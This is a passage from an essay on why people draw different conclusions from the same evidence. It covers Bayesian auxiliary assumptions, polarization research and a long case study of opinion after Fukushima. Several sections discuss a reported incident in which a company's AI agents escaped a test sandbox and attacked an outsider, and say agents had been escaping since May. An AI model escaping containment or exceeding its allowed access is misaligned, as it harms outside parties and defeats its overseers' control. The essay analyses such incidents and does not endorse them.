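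Jern and colleagues also proposed possible explanations for the 1979 death penalty experiment. In one, participants believe that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect, so they see an unwelcome study as a product of expert bias. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the data couldn't rule this explanation out, and the later replications suggest there may have been less to explain than it seemed.

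### Two readings of one breach

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two readers each give a 20% chance to H, the hypothesis that advanced AI will be hard to control, and then learn that a company's agents have escaped from a test and attacked an outsider. Both accept the following chances of such a breach.

| The company's precautions | Chance of a breach if H is true | Chance of a breach if H is false |
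|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Lax | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the company took good precautions, a breach is ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false, but if its precautions were lax, a breach is likely whether or not H is true. The two readers disagree only about whether the precautions were lax. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that they were, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance.

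For the first reader, the chance of a breach is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if H is true, and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the reader's confidence in H rises from 20% to about 23%. For the second reader, the chances are 0.53 and 0.115. The ratio is about 4.6, so confidence in H rises to about 54%.

The readers agreed exactly about AI before the breach, and now they are about 30 percentage points apart. Their disagreement comes from an auxiliary assumption, a background belief that determines what an incident implies for the main hypothesis. Both moved in the same direction, so this isn't belief polarization, but someone listening to them argue might well conclude, wrongly, that one was ignoring the evidence.

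The breach also changes what both readers believe about the company. The first becomes 98% sure that the precautions were lax, and the second goes from 10% to 36%. If investigators then establish whether the precautions were lax or good, the disagreement disappears. Both readers give H about 22% if the precautions were lax and about 71% if they were good.

These figures assume that each reader thinks lax precautions are equally likely whether or not AI is hard to control, so the same 90% and 10% appear on both sides of the calculation. Without this assumption, learning that a company was careless may itself be evidence for H. A third reader might also start at 20%, but think there is a 90% chance of lax precautions if H is true and a 40% chance if it is false. This reader might think AI will be hard to control partly because companies won't bother to control it. After learning of both the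 breach and the carelessness, this reader would put H at 39% instead of 22%.

"The company was careless" can be a reason to worry either less or more about AI. A security engineer who claims only that competent people could contain these agents can reasonably treat OpenAI's carelessness as a separate matter. Kapoor and Narayanan can't do so as easily, because they expect institutions to manage the risks, and a leading company's failure to take basic precautions is evidence against that.

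### Two readings of one warning

In the second invented example, a company publishes an alarming report about its own models. Two readers again give H a 20% chance, and they agree on these chances that the report would appear.

| Kind of company | Chance of an alarming report if H is true | Chance of an alarming report if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Exaggerates | 0.3 | 0.6 |

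A candid company raises the alarm more often when the danger is real, whereas an exaggerating company tends to advertise how dangerous its products are while they are safely under control and to go quiet when the danger is real enough to frighten regulators. As before, the calculation treats the kind of company as independent of H.

| Reader | Confidence in H beforehand | After the report | If the company had published nothing |
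|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the company is candid | 20% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% sure the company is candid | 20% | 13% | 28% |

This time the readers move in opposite directions, even though both follow the same rule. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4 for the trusting reader and about 0.6 for the distrustful one, so one finds the report worrying and the other finds it reassuring.

However, ordinary distrust isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose an exaggerating company would publish alarming reports 60% of the time whether or not H was true. Reports from such a company would be worthless as evidence, but the distrustful reader would still allow for the small chance that the company was candid, and would end up at about 21%. To become less worried, the reader has to believe that the company is less likely to raise the alarm when alarm is justified than when it isn't. Thickstun's remark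 that investors hear a story about danger as a story about power is a good reason to give OpenAI's warnings little weight, but not to find them comforting.

### Which belief takes the blame?

Philosophers of science have discussed a more general version of this problem for over a century. Pierre Duhem and later W. V. O. Quine argued that scientists can't test a hypothesis by itself, because any prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. As Gershman (2019) points out, people can therefore protect a theory from almost any evidence if they are willing to invent new auxiliary assumptions.

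Psychologists usually consider this a flaw in human reasoning, but Gershman notes that it can also lead to discoveries. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory, which replaced Newton's, eventually explained the orbit.

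Bayes' rule can be used to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem can't be solved. His alternative isolates the effect of learning that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. How much the probability of each falls then depends on how probable it was beforehand.

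Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that known methods can control today's agents and 60% likely that AI companies use those methods, and treats the two claims as independent. If both were true, an attack like the one in July shouldn't have happened. Before the attack, this person would have put the chance that both were true at 54%, that only the first was at 36%, that only the second was at 6%, and that neither was at 4%. The attack rules out the first possibility, leaving 46%. The claim about methods is true in 36 of those 46 points, so its probability falls from 90% to 78%, while the claim about companies is true in only 6, so its probability falls from 60% to 13%.

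A person who had been 90% sure of each claim would become only 47% sure of each. So someone who already doubted AI companies can blame them for an incident and stay nearly as confident in the theory, but someone who had confidently expected the companies to be careful would lose much more confidence in it.

### Why more incidents may not bring agreement

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out a classic reason to think that enough incidents will settle the argument. A Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis some probability will eventually learn that it is true, provided the evidence is informative. Two people who keep seeing the same evidence should therefore come to agree, even if they started far apart.

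Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed how much this depends on people knowing what the evidence means. In the breach example, all four chances are different, so readers who watched hundreds of similar tests at one company could tell from the rate of breaches whether its precautions were lax and whether H was true. But suppose they aren't sure that a lax company has breaches 70% of the time when H is false, and think the figure could be 80%. A rate of 80% would then fit either view of H. Further incidents would only make their estimate of the rate more precise, and each reader could keep preferring the explanation that seemed more likely at the start.

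Even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can be enough. Two people can each be almost certain that they will eventually learn the truth, and almost certain that they will still disagree substantially. They may come close to agreement for a long time, because they learn the same thing from the broad pattern of the evidence, and then drift apart again over its finer details. Acemoglu and colleagues found that whether this happens depends partly on how likely people think very odd patterns in the evidence are. If they consider such patterns vanishingly improbable, as under a normal bell curve, small doubts have little effect on whether they eventually agree.

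More evidence can change what the earlier evidence seems to mean. In one of their examples, inspectors looking for a secret weapons programme find radioactive residue at three sites, which looks like proof of a programme. If they then find residue everywhere in the country, they should suspect that their detectors are faulty. Similarly, if every AI company began reporting a rogue agent each week, a sensible reader might question what the companies were counting as a rogue agent.

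*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that even an endless supply of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational people will avoid polarization. In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, Freeborn (2024) simulates people who see the same evidence and agree on how their beliefs bear on each other, but start with different degrees of confidence in those beliefs. When the simulated people's beliefs spread apart overall, they always sort into groups with matching opinions on several subjects. Someone who distrusts scientific institutions, for example, may come to doubt both vaccines and climate science.

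Freeborn adds that his simulated people should come to agree if the evidence is enough to settle all their beliefs, including the background ones. This suggests that another breach may do less to bring opponents together than good evidence about how careful or honest a company is.

### Searching harder for flaws

The people in the examples so far had identical evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that people who have read exactly the same studies may still differ in their total evidence, because they have thought about those studies differently.

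Kelly imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues who doubts that humans have immortal souls. Socrates gives him an argument that they do. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he thinks no more about it. The second also suspects a mistake, but he examines the argument much more closely than he otherwise would have and finds a real one. The first is generally being unreasonable, but the second isn't, because hoping to find a flaw doesn't make the flaw any less real.

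Kelly thinks people usually behave more like the second Cebes, and that many of the faults they find in unwelcome evidence are real. They also search harder for other explanations of that evidence. If one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour, a supporter may immediately accept that executions deter murder, while an opponent looks for another difference between the states that could explain the gap. If the opponent finds a plausible one, the murder rates are weaker evidence for deterrence than they first appeared, at least for anyone who knows about it. Kelly distinguishes evidence in the narrow sense, which is the data, from evidence in the broad sense, which also includes the possible explanations a person has thought of.

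A doubter reading about the Hugging Face attack would have had more reason to look for explanations other than misalignment, and several were available, including the missing safeguards and the impossible tasks. Someone who had expected misaligned agents might have stopped looking sooner, though Alexander, who did expect them, still listed several points against his own view. Because this difference comes from which explanations people have thought of, opponents could reduce it by sharing theirs with each other.

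This defence doesn't work as well for people who know they have the habit. Kelly compares it to hearing about Leopold only from a friend who passes on every bad story about him and none of the good ones. A listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn that the friend is doing this, and should then reconsider. Similarly, someone who knows that they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in the beliefs this has protected. Kelly wrote when belief polarization seemed much better established than it does now, but his argument depends only on the uneven scrutiny, which later experiments have continued to find.

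### Can people see their own drift coming?

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst objects that people can often predict how their own views will change, an important feature of real disagreement that models like the one by Jern and colleagues leave out. After school, Dorst went to a liberal university in a city, while a friend became a bartender in a rural town. Neither had a strong opinion about whether guns make people safer, but both could guess which way each would lean. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he could predict that he would probably come to accept it at Oxford and reject it at Harvard.

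A standard Bayesian can't expect anything like this. Their probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and Dorst calls it Reflection. The reasoning is that if you expect to be more worried about AI once you're better informed, you already have a reason to be more worried now.

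The alarming report example follows this rule. The distrustful reader thinks there is a 51% chance that the company will publish, which would lower their confidence in H to 13%, and a 49% chance that it won't, which would raise it to 28%. The average is 20%, which is where the reader started. The trusting reader's possible changes also average to zero. Someone who already knew the report was coming could predict that the two readers would move apart, but neither reader could expect to move in a particular direction.

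An orthodox Bayesian can reply that people's views do drift predictably and that this is irrational. Someone who plans to read only alarming books about AI should allow for that, just as the listener should allow for the friend's stories about Leopold. Dorst doesn't want to accept this, partly because his own political views were as predictable as his friend's. He would have to say that he believes guns make people less safe and that this belief is irrational, which is incoherent. That is a good reason to look for another explanation, but it isn't evidence that the other explanation is true.

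Dorst's own account relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how confident to be. He illustrates it with a word puzzle in which a player has a few seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make a word. A player who sees PLANET knows that it can, but one who sees nothing doesn't know whether there is no word or they have missed an obvious one.

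Suppose someone tosses a coin and gives a player called Haley a solvable word puzzle if it lands heads and an unsolvable one if it lands tails. She finds the word in half of the solvable puzzles. On the standard account, she should become certain of heads if she finds a word, and her confidence in heads should drop to one third if she doesn't. She finds a word a quarter of the time, so her average confidence afterwards is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. That is the same as her confidence before she saw the puzzle, so she can't expect it to rise or fall.

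Dorst thinks Haley can do better, because some letters look as if they should make a word, even when she can't find it or be sure the hint is real. In his model, her confidence in heads should rise to two thirds if she has missed a word and fall to one third if there isn't one. Her average confidence is then ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ + ¼ × 1, or about 58%. Her estimates are never less accurate than the standard ones and are sometimes more accurate. Yet she can expect in advance to become more confident of heads. A player whose puzzles are solvable when the coin lands tails should, on average, become more confident of tails.

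Dorst tested this in an experiment. People whose words signalled heads ended up 57.7% confident in heads on average, and those whose words signalled tails ended up 36.3% confident in heads. Other participants judged coin tosses from marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but its meaning was clear. The heads and tails groups among these participants diverged much less.

Reading a long incident report may be a similar kind of search. One reader might look for signs that the agents were scheming, and another for security lapses. Each would be surer how to interpret a clear example than the absence of one. Over several reports, each could collect clear findings that support the explanation they were looking for.

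Dorst considers several objections. One is that if Haley can respond to a hint, she should be able to tell that she has received it, so her evidence isn't ambiguous. He answers that people can be sensitive to things without being certain of them, as someone can be humble without knowing it. Explaining the large, confident shifts seen in politics is harder than explaining a small expected shift. If Haley thinks a claim is 50% likely but is nearly sure that she will end up 90% confident in it, she must think her future self will probably be overconfident. Dorst therefore has to relax his original standard that a rational person would always trust their future self to make any decision for them. He requires only that each step be expected to improve accuracy on the question the person cares about, and allows them to forget other details along the way. He admits that some readers will not accept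 this weaker standard.

Dorst's experiment shows that people drift in the direction he predicted, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. They may underestimate how much a failed search should lower their confidence, and find this easier to judge with marbles than with words. If Dorst is wrong, people who can predict that next year's AI incidents will make them surer of their present view should either be surer now or suspect that they are biased.

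### How to tell an explanation from an excuse

Careful reasoners can diverge because they rely on different auxiliary assumptions, but anyone can claim that this is why they disagree. One way to check is to ask whether they held the assumption before the incident. Security engineers had complained about leaky sandboxes for decades, so they didn't invent that complaint to explain away the July attack. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected companies to be more careful, so blaming OpenAI's carelessness required them to admit they had been wrong, which they did.

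It also matters whether people apply the assumption equally to evidence they like. The distrustful reader in the second example becomes less worried when the company publishes an alarming report, so should become more worried when it says nothing. A reader who would also find silence reassuring isn't relying on a belief about the company. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, which no set of background beliefs can make rational.

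Someone who dismisses OpenAI's statements about misaligned models as marketing shouldn't then accept, on the company's word, that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents. A reader can still be consistent while trusting a company's admissions more than its reassurances. But a reader who does this and worries about loss of control must also accept OpenAI's admission that it missed early warning signs, which may make the breach weaker evidence for their view.

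An assumption adopted only after an incident may still be correct, as the discovery of Neptune showed, but it needs to lead to a further prediction that people can check. In July, Neff inferred from the breach that OpenAI's sandbox hadn't been secure enough, and in August the company's own chronology showed that agents had been escaping the sandbox since May. The people who called the incident a marketing stunt had also made a new assumption, but it fitted the order of events badly.

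## What happened to the nuclear power dispute after Fukushima?

The dispute over nuclear power allows a longer test of these ideas than AI yet can. Researchers had surveyed many people about nuclear energy before the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and some researchers surveyed the same people again afterward.

### The accident and its victims

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water knocked out the backup power that kept the reactors cool. Three reactor cores melted, explosions wrecked some of the buildings, and radioactive material escaped. According to *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018), more than 150,000 people had to leave the area, and Tokyo avoided an evacuation only because the wind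 turned.

The earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people, but radiation killed very few, as far as anyone can tell. The Japanese government has attributed one plant worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, and a United Nations scientific committee reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly traceable to it. Evacuating was more dangerous than the radiation. Fukushima Prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 deaths from the disaster's aftermath, many of them among old or sick people who had to move in a hurry or live for years in temporary housing.

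Supporters of nuclear power could say that an extreme tsunami had hit an old, badly protected plant, and that even then the radiation had done little harm. *The irrational fear of radiation* (2015) criticizes journalists for turning a natural disaster into a man-made one as soon as they noticed the power station. Opponents could argue that no country could rule out a severe accident if Japan, which was rich and famous for its engineering, couldn't. New Left Review's *How the Greens Learned to Love Nuclear Power* says Americans already know it could happen to them, since the United States has four nuclear plants near the fault lines of the Pacific coast.

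People had divided in a similar way over Chernobyl. In slides summarising a British study from the 1980s, Poortinga (2014) reports that supporters of nuclear power saw Chernobyl as an isolated event or blamed conditions specific to it, while opponents saw it as evidence that the technology is inherently unsafe. But supporters who had blamed Soviet reactors and Soviet management couldn't use that explanation for Japan, so they had to rely mainly on the tsunami to explain Fukushima.

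### Why Merkel turned against nuclear power

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and a trained physicist, had supported nuclear power. In the autumn of 2010 her government extended the lives of Germany's reactors, in some cases until 2036. Seven months later it decided to close them all by 2022 (Henning and Schwarz, 2011, *German Chancellor Merkel’s nuclear about-face*, World Socialist Web Site).

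Merkel gave her reason to parliament in June 2011, in the speech *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (Merkel, 2011). She said she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that the worst would not happen in practice in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards, and now it had. She said everybody knew that a tsunami like Japan's would not occur in Germany, but she was concerned about whether politicians could rely on experts' probability calculations.

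This argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose reactors have a severe accident once in 100,000 reactor-years if the experts' calculations are right, and once in 10,000 if they are too optimistic. The world's reactors ran for roughly 10,000 reactor-years between Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of exactly one severe accident in that time (counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one) is about 9% if the calculations are right and 37%, about four times as high, if they are too optimistic. Someone who had put the chance that the experts were too optimistic at 10% should now raise it to 31%. An opponent who had started at 70% should rise to about 90%. Both become more worried, but they remain about 60 percentage points apart.

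The German government had also appointed an ethics commission. According to *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, an account by the environment ministry (BMU), the commission concluded that the risks of nuclear energy might not have changed, but that people's perception of them had. Merkel could agree with this, since German reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in February, but she had learned something about how far to trust estimates of the risk.

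Merkel also had political reasons to change course. Her party faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg on March 27, after which the Greens took over the state government. Two days after the tsunami, she called the disaster a turning point in an interview with ARD (2011), a German public broadcaster, long before anybody could have studied what had gone wrong. But she applied the same reasoning to blackouts as to nuclear accidents. She told parliament that she would no longer rely on assurances that a national blackout was extremely unlikely, so the electricity regulator would be able to keep one of the closed reactors in reserve for the next two winters. Her willingness to make an argument for keeping a reactor available suggests that she wasn't just looking for an excuse to drop nuclear power.

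### Why Monbiot turned towards it

George Monbiot, a British environmental journalist, changed his mind in the opposite direction within eleven days of the tsunami, going from neutral about nuclear power to supporting it. Monbiot (2011) wrote in the Guardian that a huge earthquake and tsunami had hit "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features", yet nobody, as far as he knew, had received a lethal dose of radiation. He still loathed "the liars who run the nuclear industry" and would have liked to close all of it if there were a harmless alternative. But he thought that countries that closed their reactors would mostly go back to fossil fuels, and that coal was a hundred times worse than nuclear power by every measure, including accidents at work and local pollution.

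He wrote during the crisis, so his confidence was premature. To put the danger in perspective, he cited radiation doses near Three Mile Island, where very little had escaped, but he couldn't judge from those doses how much was escaping in Japan. Later findings about radiation deaths have nonetheless largely supported his view. He didn't mention the toll of the evacuation, most of which was still to come.

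Monbiot and Merkel both held intermediate positions before they changed their minds. Monbiot had once opposed nuclear power but had called himself neutral since 2009, as Green Left's *George Monbiot's nuclear mistakes* (2011) pointed out, and a few days before his article he had listed four conditions on which he would stop objecting to it. Merkel's government had described nuclear power in 2010 as a bridge to renewable energy, not a permanent source, according to Germany's economics ministry (BMWi 2011). Her new closing date was only a year later than the one an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had set. Other people's views shifted too, and the science writer Matt Ridley noted that his doubts about nuclear power had been growing just as Monbiot lost his.

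As with the false alarms at NORAD, the danger of nuclear power depends on both how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. Merkel learned mainly that severe accidents were more likely than she had believed, while Monbiot learned mainly that one could kill fewer people than he had feared. A reader could accept both lessons and still think nuclear power was about as dangerous as before.

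Merkel and Monbiot agreed on much of what would follow. She told parliament that Germany needed to finish about ten gigawatts of fossil-fuel power stations by 2013 and add at least ten more, probably twenty, over the next decade. They disagreed about how to compare the damage. Merkel said that the consequences of a nuclear disaster were so devastating and far-reaching in space and time that they far exceeded the risks of every other energy source. Monbiot thought the routine harm from coal was far worse. They could not learn from Fukushima how many years of dirty air are as bad as one evacuated region.

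### The same people, before and after

For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the Swiss researchers Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed 790 people five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly afterwards. On average, people became less willing to accept nuclear power, less trusting of those in charge of it, and more negative about its risks and benefits. But their trust in the industry and its overseers before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards, and trust continued to shape how they judged both risks and benefits.

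Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately on average, but answers in the three surveys were highly correlated, so those who liked nuclear power most in 2010 still tended to like it most a year later. Participants' earlier attitudes also strongly influenced how they judged plans for a future with more or less nuclear power.

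Most people's views therefore seem to have shifted in the same direction, while their order from most supportive to most opposed stayed about the same. This is close to the parallel updating that Coppock describes. It isn't quite proof, because a high correlation would also appear if supporters had moved a long way and opponents, who had little further to go, had hardly moved. In that case the gap between them would have narrowed. The surveys also had no comparison group of Swiss people who never heard about Fukushima. By October 2011 the Swiss government had announced a plan to give up nuclear power, so the last survey measured reactions to that as well.

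Some people did change sides. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, compared the answers 561 Swiss people gave about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk in nuclear power after the accident, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents. Those who switched had mainly changed their minds about its benefits. An accident doesn't obviously make electricity less useful, but the public debate may have persuaded them that Switzerland could manage without nuclear power, or they may have come to dislike it for other reasons and then rated its benefits lower to match.

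### How British supporters kept their view

In Britain the average barely moved for long. Poortinga (2013) used several national surveys from before and after the accident to compare Britain with Japan. British attitudes remained stable, while trust collapsed in Japan, where the public had been less supportive even beforehand. He had expected otherwise. British people had only reluctantly accepted nuclear power as a way to limit climate change, and he told PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect* that he and his colleagues had predicted this acceptance would evaporate. (In a focus group in 2002, a man from Norwich had compared the choice between nuclear power and climate change to choosing between a collision with a truck and one with a tree.)

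One of Poortinga's explanations was that British people blamed the accident on an earthquake and a tsunami, which they did not expect at home. But he added that it could also be called a man-made disaster, as it was in the official report. If complacent regulators caused the accident, Britain has much less reason to feel safe just because it has few earthquakes. Here again, what people concluded about their own country depended on their background beliefs about what had caused the accident.

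In *Reconciling nuclear risk*, Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015) looked more closely at how supporters reasoned. About a month after the accident, 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield had to design an electricity supply for Britain from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports. The mix had to meet all of the demand, and no source could supply more than half. On average, participants used about as much nuclear power as a separate group had a year before the accident. The 72 who supported nuclear power got more than a third of their electricity from it, while everyone else got about a tenth.

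On average, supporters agreed that Fukushima had led them to choose slightly less nuclear power. They also thought another such disaster was less likely than other participants did. But once Jones and colleagues accounted for general support for nuclear power, beliefs about disaster risk no longer helped to predict how much of it people chose. The useful predictors were believing that Britain needed nuclear power, believing that it would make energy supplies more secure, and claiming to know a lot about electricity.

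Earlier research on Chernobyl had found that supporters of nuclear power defended their position in four ways. They called the accident rare, said it had little relevance to Britain, emphasised the benefits of nuclear power, or argued that the industry would become safer as a result. The supporters in Jones and colleagues' study seem to have relied mainly on the benefits. A person can think an accident terrible and still prefer nuclear power to whatever would replace it, so this needn't be evasion. The sample was small, though, and came from one university. Participants had also read beforehand that the British government wanted nuclear power to continue, and supporters said this had influenced them.

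### Polls in forty countries

According to a summary in *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016), the largest early poll, by WIN-Gallup, covered 42 countries within about a month of the accident and found that support for nuclear power had fallen in 40 of them. Like the death penalty experiments, the poll had the weakness of asking people afterwards how their opinions had changed. Bauer and colleagues compared such answers with polls taken at the time and found that people overstated how much their opinions had changed.

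Researchers who used such polls to explain why some countries reacted more strongly than others reached contradictory results. One team concluded that support fell more in countries further from Japan, and thought press censorship made a difference. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which draws on more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, reports that support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors, and that press freedom made no difference.

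Bauer and colleagues instead used polls from 1996 to 2016 in at least 23 countries. Apart from a country's dependence on nuclear power, physical facts such as its distance from Japan explained little of how its people reacted to Fukushima. Their reactions were better explained by their response to Chernobyl, their usual level of support for nuclear power, and how that support had been changing before the accident. With so few countries and several possible factors, some explanation was likely to fit fairly well, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It matches, at the level of whole countries, the Swiss finding that earlier attitudes shape the response.

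The clearest sign of real polarization comes from the United States. *Partisan amplification of risk* (Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2014) compared nationally representative surveys from before and after the accident and found that conservatives saw less risk in nuclear power afterwards. Following the news more closely strengthened the differences between ideological groups. It is hard to see why so many conservatives would have independently reasoned as Monbiot did, so they may have been reacting to weeks of political argument about Fukushima as much as to the accident. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a pro-nuclear review of fifty years of research, concludes that Americans care little about the subject and mostly give answers that express their political and cultural identity.

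That can't be the whole explanation, because American opinion overall moved against nuclear power. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans opposed expanding it just after the accident, up from 41% in February 2010. But opposition had already reached 47% by October 2010, so about half of the rise came before the tsunami.

### How long it lasted

Public acceptance of nuclear power recovered within months in Britain, but *Understanding Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy After the Fukushima Accident* found that in Switzerland it was still lower in 2013 than before the accident. Swiss news coverage recovered sooner than public acceptance did, but only partly. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2018) reports that coverage of nuclear power's benefits returned to about its earlier level, while coverage of its dangers stayed high.

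*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* describes a survey near a Chinese nuclear plant three years after the Fukushima accident. People's fear had partly subsided, and acceptance had recovered most among those whose acceptance had fallen most. But people were more opposed than before to having a plant in their own city, and much less willing to tolerate even minor incidents. A poll on general support for nuclear power would not have shown this.

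*Natural Disaster, Policy Action, and Mental Well-Being* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the meltdown increased concern about the environment by 20% in Germany, more than 5,000 miles away. That concern then eased, partly because the government had announced nuclear plant closures. A policy made in response to a fear can reduce that fear, so it is difficult to tell from later polls whether people have changed their minds about the danger.

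Changes in opinion that follow an accident can also have other causes. In figures published by CBS News, American support for building more reactors fell from 69% in 1977 to 34% in 1986, a drop that people often blame on Three Mile Island. But Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* dates the drop to about three years after that accident, when the energy crisis had passed and few people saw a need for new plants. The industry was in trouble even before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of the reactor orders American companies cancelled between 1960 and 2010 had been cancelled by then.

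### What governments did

| Country | Before the accident | In 2011 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Had just postponed an exit planned a decade earlier | Closed eight reactors and set 2022 as the end | Closed the last three in April 2023 |
| Japan | Planned to expand nuclear power | Began taking reactors offline for checks | Set up a new regulator, and has restarted reactors since 2015 |
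| Britain | Planned new reactors, with support from the main parties | Kept its plans | Is building new reactors |
| France | Got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors | Kept its commitment | Planned to reduce its dependence, then ordered a return to building |

Britain and France mostly carried on as before. Jones and colleagues note that most countries that already relied on nuclear power did the same, while Belgium, Germany and Switzerland turned away from it. French policy later wavered. One government passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, but its successors gave up that target and announced new reactors in 2022.

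The Fukushima accident explains why Germany decided to give up nuclear power when it did, but positions the country had already formed explain the direction it took. Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for forty years. German news coverage was already mostly sceptical by 1972, according to research that Bauer and colleagues cite, and by 2011 the country had a strong Green party and an exit plan it had only just postponed. Without that history, the government could hardly have agreed on an exit in under four months. Parliament passed the exit law by a large majority on June 30, 2011. Without the accident, the government would probably have kept its reactors running well past 2022, since it had gone to some trouble the previous autumn to let them.

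Japan is harder to fit into this pattern. It had wanted more nuclear power, and the accident gave it the strongest reason to reconsider. It never passed a law to give up nuclear power, but for almost two years from September 2013 it had no reactor running. The Economist's *Nuclear power must be well regulated, not ditched* credits Japan with reducing power companies' influence over their regulator, and says the new regulator has made reopening plants harder than the government would like. By early 2026 Japan had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident. The latest, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted that winter and belongs to Tepco, which ran Fukushima.

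Public opinion has moved back towards nuclear power too, though mostly for reasons unrelated to reactor safety. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas became scarce and expensive in Europe and Asia. Germany kept its last three reactors running a few months past the deadline, and when it closed them, 59% of Germans in an ARD poll called the exit a mistake. In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found that most Japanese favoured restarting reactors, the first such majority since the accident. In the United States, Gallup's 2025 poll put support for nuclear energy at 61%, one point below its record from the year before Fukushima.

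Opinion shifted in 2022 because people needed the electricity more, not because anyone had discovered that reactors were safer than they had seemed in 2011. This fits what Siegrist and colleagues found about the Swiss who changed sides, what Jones and colleagues found about British supporters, and what happened in America after the energy crisis of the 1970s. In all four cases, opinions followed the perceived benefits of nuclear power at least as closely as its perceived risks.

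### What the accident settled

The accident did settle some questions of engineering and regulation. The plant's original designers had planned for a tsunami of only about three metres. Tepco later raised its estimate to about six, but the waves that flooded the plant were more than twice that height. Emergency generators stood where water could reach them. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both accept these findings, and Monbiot had complained of poor design and corner-cutting within days of the accident.

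The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. So the earthquake alone doesn't explain the Fukushima accident, and a better-placed plant could survive much the same conditions. Supporters of nuclear power can fairly take this as evidence that good engineering works. Opponents can reply that engineers have to get such decisions right everywhere, for every kind of hazard, before the hazard arrives. Both are right, so it would be useful for inspectors to investigate how many other plants have a weakness that nobody has checked.

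The accident also made it much harder to defend nuclear power by arguing that only a badly run dictatorship could let a reactor melt down and contaminate a region.

The Fukushima accident could not settle how to count the deaths in the evacuation. Opponents can count them against nuclear power, since nobody would have left without the accident. Supporters can blame exaggerated fear of radiation and say that many of the victims would have been safer staying where they were. Better estimates of how much the radiation would have harmed people who stayed might bring the two sides closer. But officials had to decide within hours, without knowing how much worse the accident would get, so ordering the evacuation could have been reasonable even if it killed more people than it saved.

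The Fukushima accident also couldn't settle how to weigh a rare disaster against constant, scattered harm. Two people could agree on the best estimates of deaths from coal and from reactors and still choose differently, because one especially dreads making a whole region uninhabitable or doesn't trust estimates for rare events.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the American accident as a model for how an AI failure might lead to regulation, but concedes that the analogy is far from perfect because the risks differ so much. Most of these differences make AI the harder case.

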